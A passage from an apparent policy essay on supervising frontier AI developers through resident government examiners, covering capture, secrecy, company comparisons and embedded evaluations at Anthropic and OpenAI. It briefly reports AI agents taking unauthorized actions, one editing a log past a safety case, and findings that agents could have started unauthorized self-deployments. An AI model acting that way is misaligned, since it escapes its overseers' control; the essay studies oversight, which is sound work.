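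Public authorities can use different definitions too. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general said that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". SB 53, the state's own reporting law, counts loss of control only if it causes death or injury, so a total under that law could be far lower than 80, even if the allegation is accurate.

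All these signs can have innocent causes. Companies reorganize for good reasons, and an infrastructure team may really have become more careful. A regulator should treat a sign as a reason to look at the logs, and impose a penalty only if the logs show that the company misled it.

### Examiners inside the company

A regulator could send its own staff to read a company's records instead of asking the company to convert them into set units. ARI would give each frontier developer a standing examination team, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people working full time on each of the eight largest US banking groups.

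Supervision of this kind is continuous, so examiners can ask for any document, question staff and investigate an odd answer without waiting for the next report. Companies find it harder to prepare for questions they can't predict than to adjust their behaviour to a standard form. The case for continuous supervision is strongest in industries, such as frontier AI, where a few complicated companies could do great harm quickly.

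ARI illustrates its proposal with a fictional developer, Unicorn AI, where 10 to 12 examiners can see test results, attempts to defeat safeguards and records of who raised a concern with whom. If an evaluation that used to take six weeks takes two, the lead examiner will notice and ask why. Larkfield's quarterly report has no field that would show the change in evaluation time.

Examiners can also test a company's claims directly. Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, proposes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that outside evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims. An examiner who doubted Larkfield's first safety case could have tried to edit the log with an agent's permissions, and would have found the flaw weeks before an agent did.

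#### What examiners save

If examiners worked on site, Larkfield might not need to prepare quarterly team reports, which would save up to 800 hours a year. It would still need to tag each task with a team, because an examiner reading an untagged log could only guess which team had set a task. Larkfield would therefore still have to spend much of the 1,500 hours on set-up.

This approach saves the developer time but takes far more of the regulator's. Twelve examiners each working 2,000 hours a year would spend 24,000 hours on one company, nearly eight times what Larkfield would spend on the whole draft rule in its first year. The comparison is rough because the examiners would look at far more than unauthorized actions. The approach is practical only because there are so few frontier developers. Financial regulators often recover the cost of examiners through fees on the companies they supervise.

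ARI would also keep some standard reports. Each quarter, developers would report the share of compute that goes to autonomous AI research and the share of the results that a person reviews. They would have four business days to report a major change. At Unicorn AI, the examiners also make their own estimates each quarter and compare them with the company's. A large difference would show that something was wrong, but agreement would be weaker evidence that the figures were right, because both sides rely on the same systems. If Larkfield's monitoring missed half of all unauthorized actions, the company and its examiners could easily report the same low figure.

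#### Capture

Examiners who work in a company's offices for years may come to share its views or hope for a job there. They have wide discretion over what to investigate, and much of their work is confidential, so outsiders may not notice if they become too lenient. Bank and nuclear regulators move examiners between companies, make them wait before joining a company they supervised, and have other officials review their work. ARI would require rotation and restrict moves between examiner jobs and jobs at developers.

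Rotation also has a drawback. An examiner who has spent two years at Larkfield knows which evaluations are thorough and which are a formality, and a replacement has to learn this from scratch. Moving a third of the team each year would keep some of that knowledge.

Private evaluators face a more immediate problem, because the companies choose them. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. It still depends on the companies for access. A government examiner with a legal right of access would be in a stronger position.

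#### Secrecy

In ARI's fictional example, government testers find that a Unicorn AI model is better at hacking than the company thought. Unicorn stops using the model internally and adds safeguards, and the public never hears about it. Good supervision may usually work this way, but the public could not easily tell it from weak supervision. ARI would publish combined figures for all developers and some summaries about safety, but readers could not learn from these how well a particular company was doing.

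METR's work at Anthropic shows how much a public report can leave out and what a reader of confidential records can add. METR reviewed 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed staff. An Anthropic co-founder described this project as separate from the company's new programme for embedded evaluators. METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and said the public version "overall understates" how much AI research was speeding up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

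Readers can't check much of the reasoning. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it. A law on government examiners could give them a similar right, so that the public at least knows when a conclusion rests on hidden evidence.

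#### Comparing companies

Examiners who follow each company's own records will describe each company in different terms. METR used Anthropic's own version of a public index of AI capabilities to estimate that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. An examiner at OpenAI might use a different index, and then nobody could tell whether a higher number meant that OpenAI's models were improving faster.

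The terms of access also vary, even within one company. In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people from Apollo Research to spend four months there studying models during training, testing and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review OpenAI's own alignment tests. If Apollo Research found more problems than Transluce, that could be because it had more time to look.

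Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a researcher who says that only two of the four seem able to interview employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. The company replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

Bank supervisors faced a related criticism after 2008 because their close attention to individual banks had led them to neglect dangers that spread between banks. They responded with more horizontal examinations, in which one team asks several companies the same questions. In early 2026, METR similarly used one process to assess Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small unauthorized deployments of themselves, but could not have made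 those deployments hard to shut down.

ARI's fictional regulator has both resident examiners, who get to know one company, and specialists, who test a single kind of risk at every company. The specialists would still need a common definition of an unauthorized action and the number of tasks each rate is based on, so a regulator with examiners at Larkfield would have good reason to keep at least the company report and the deployment entries.
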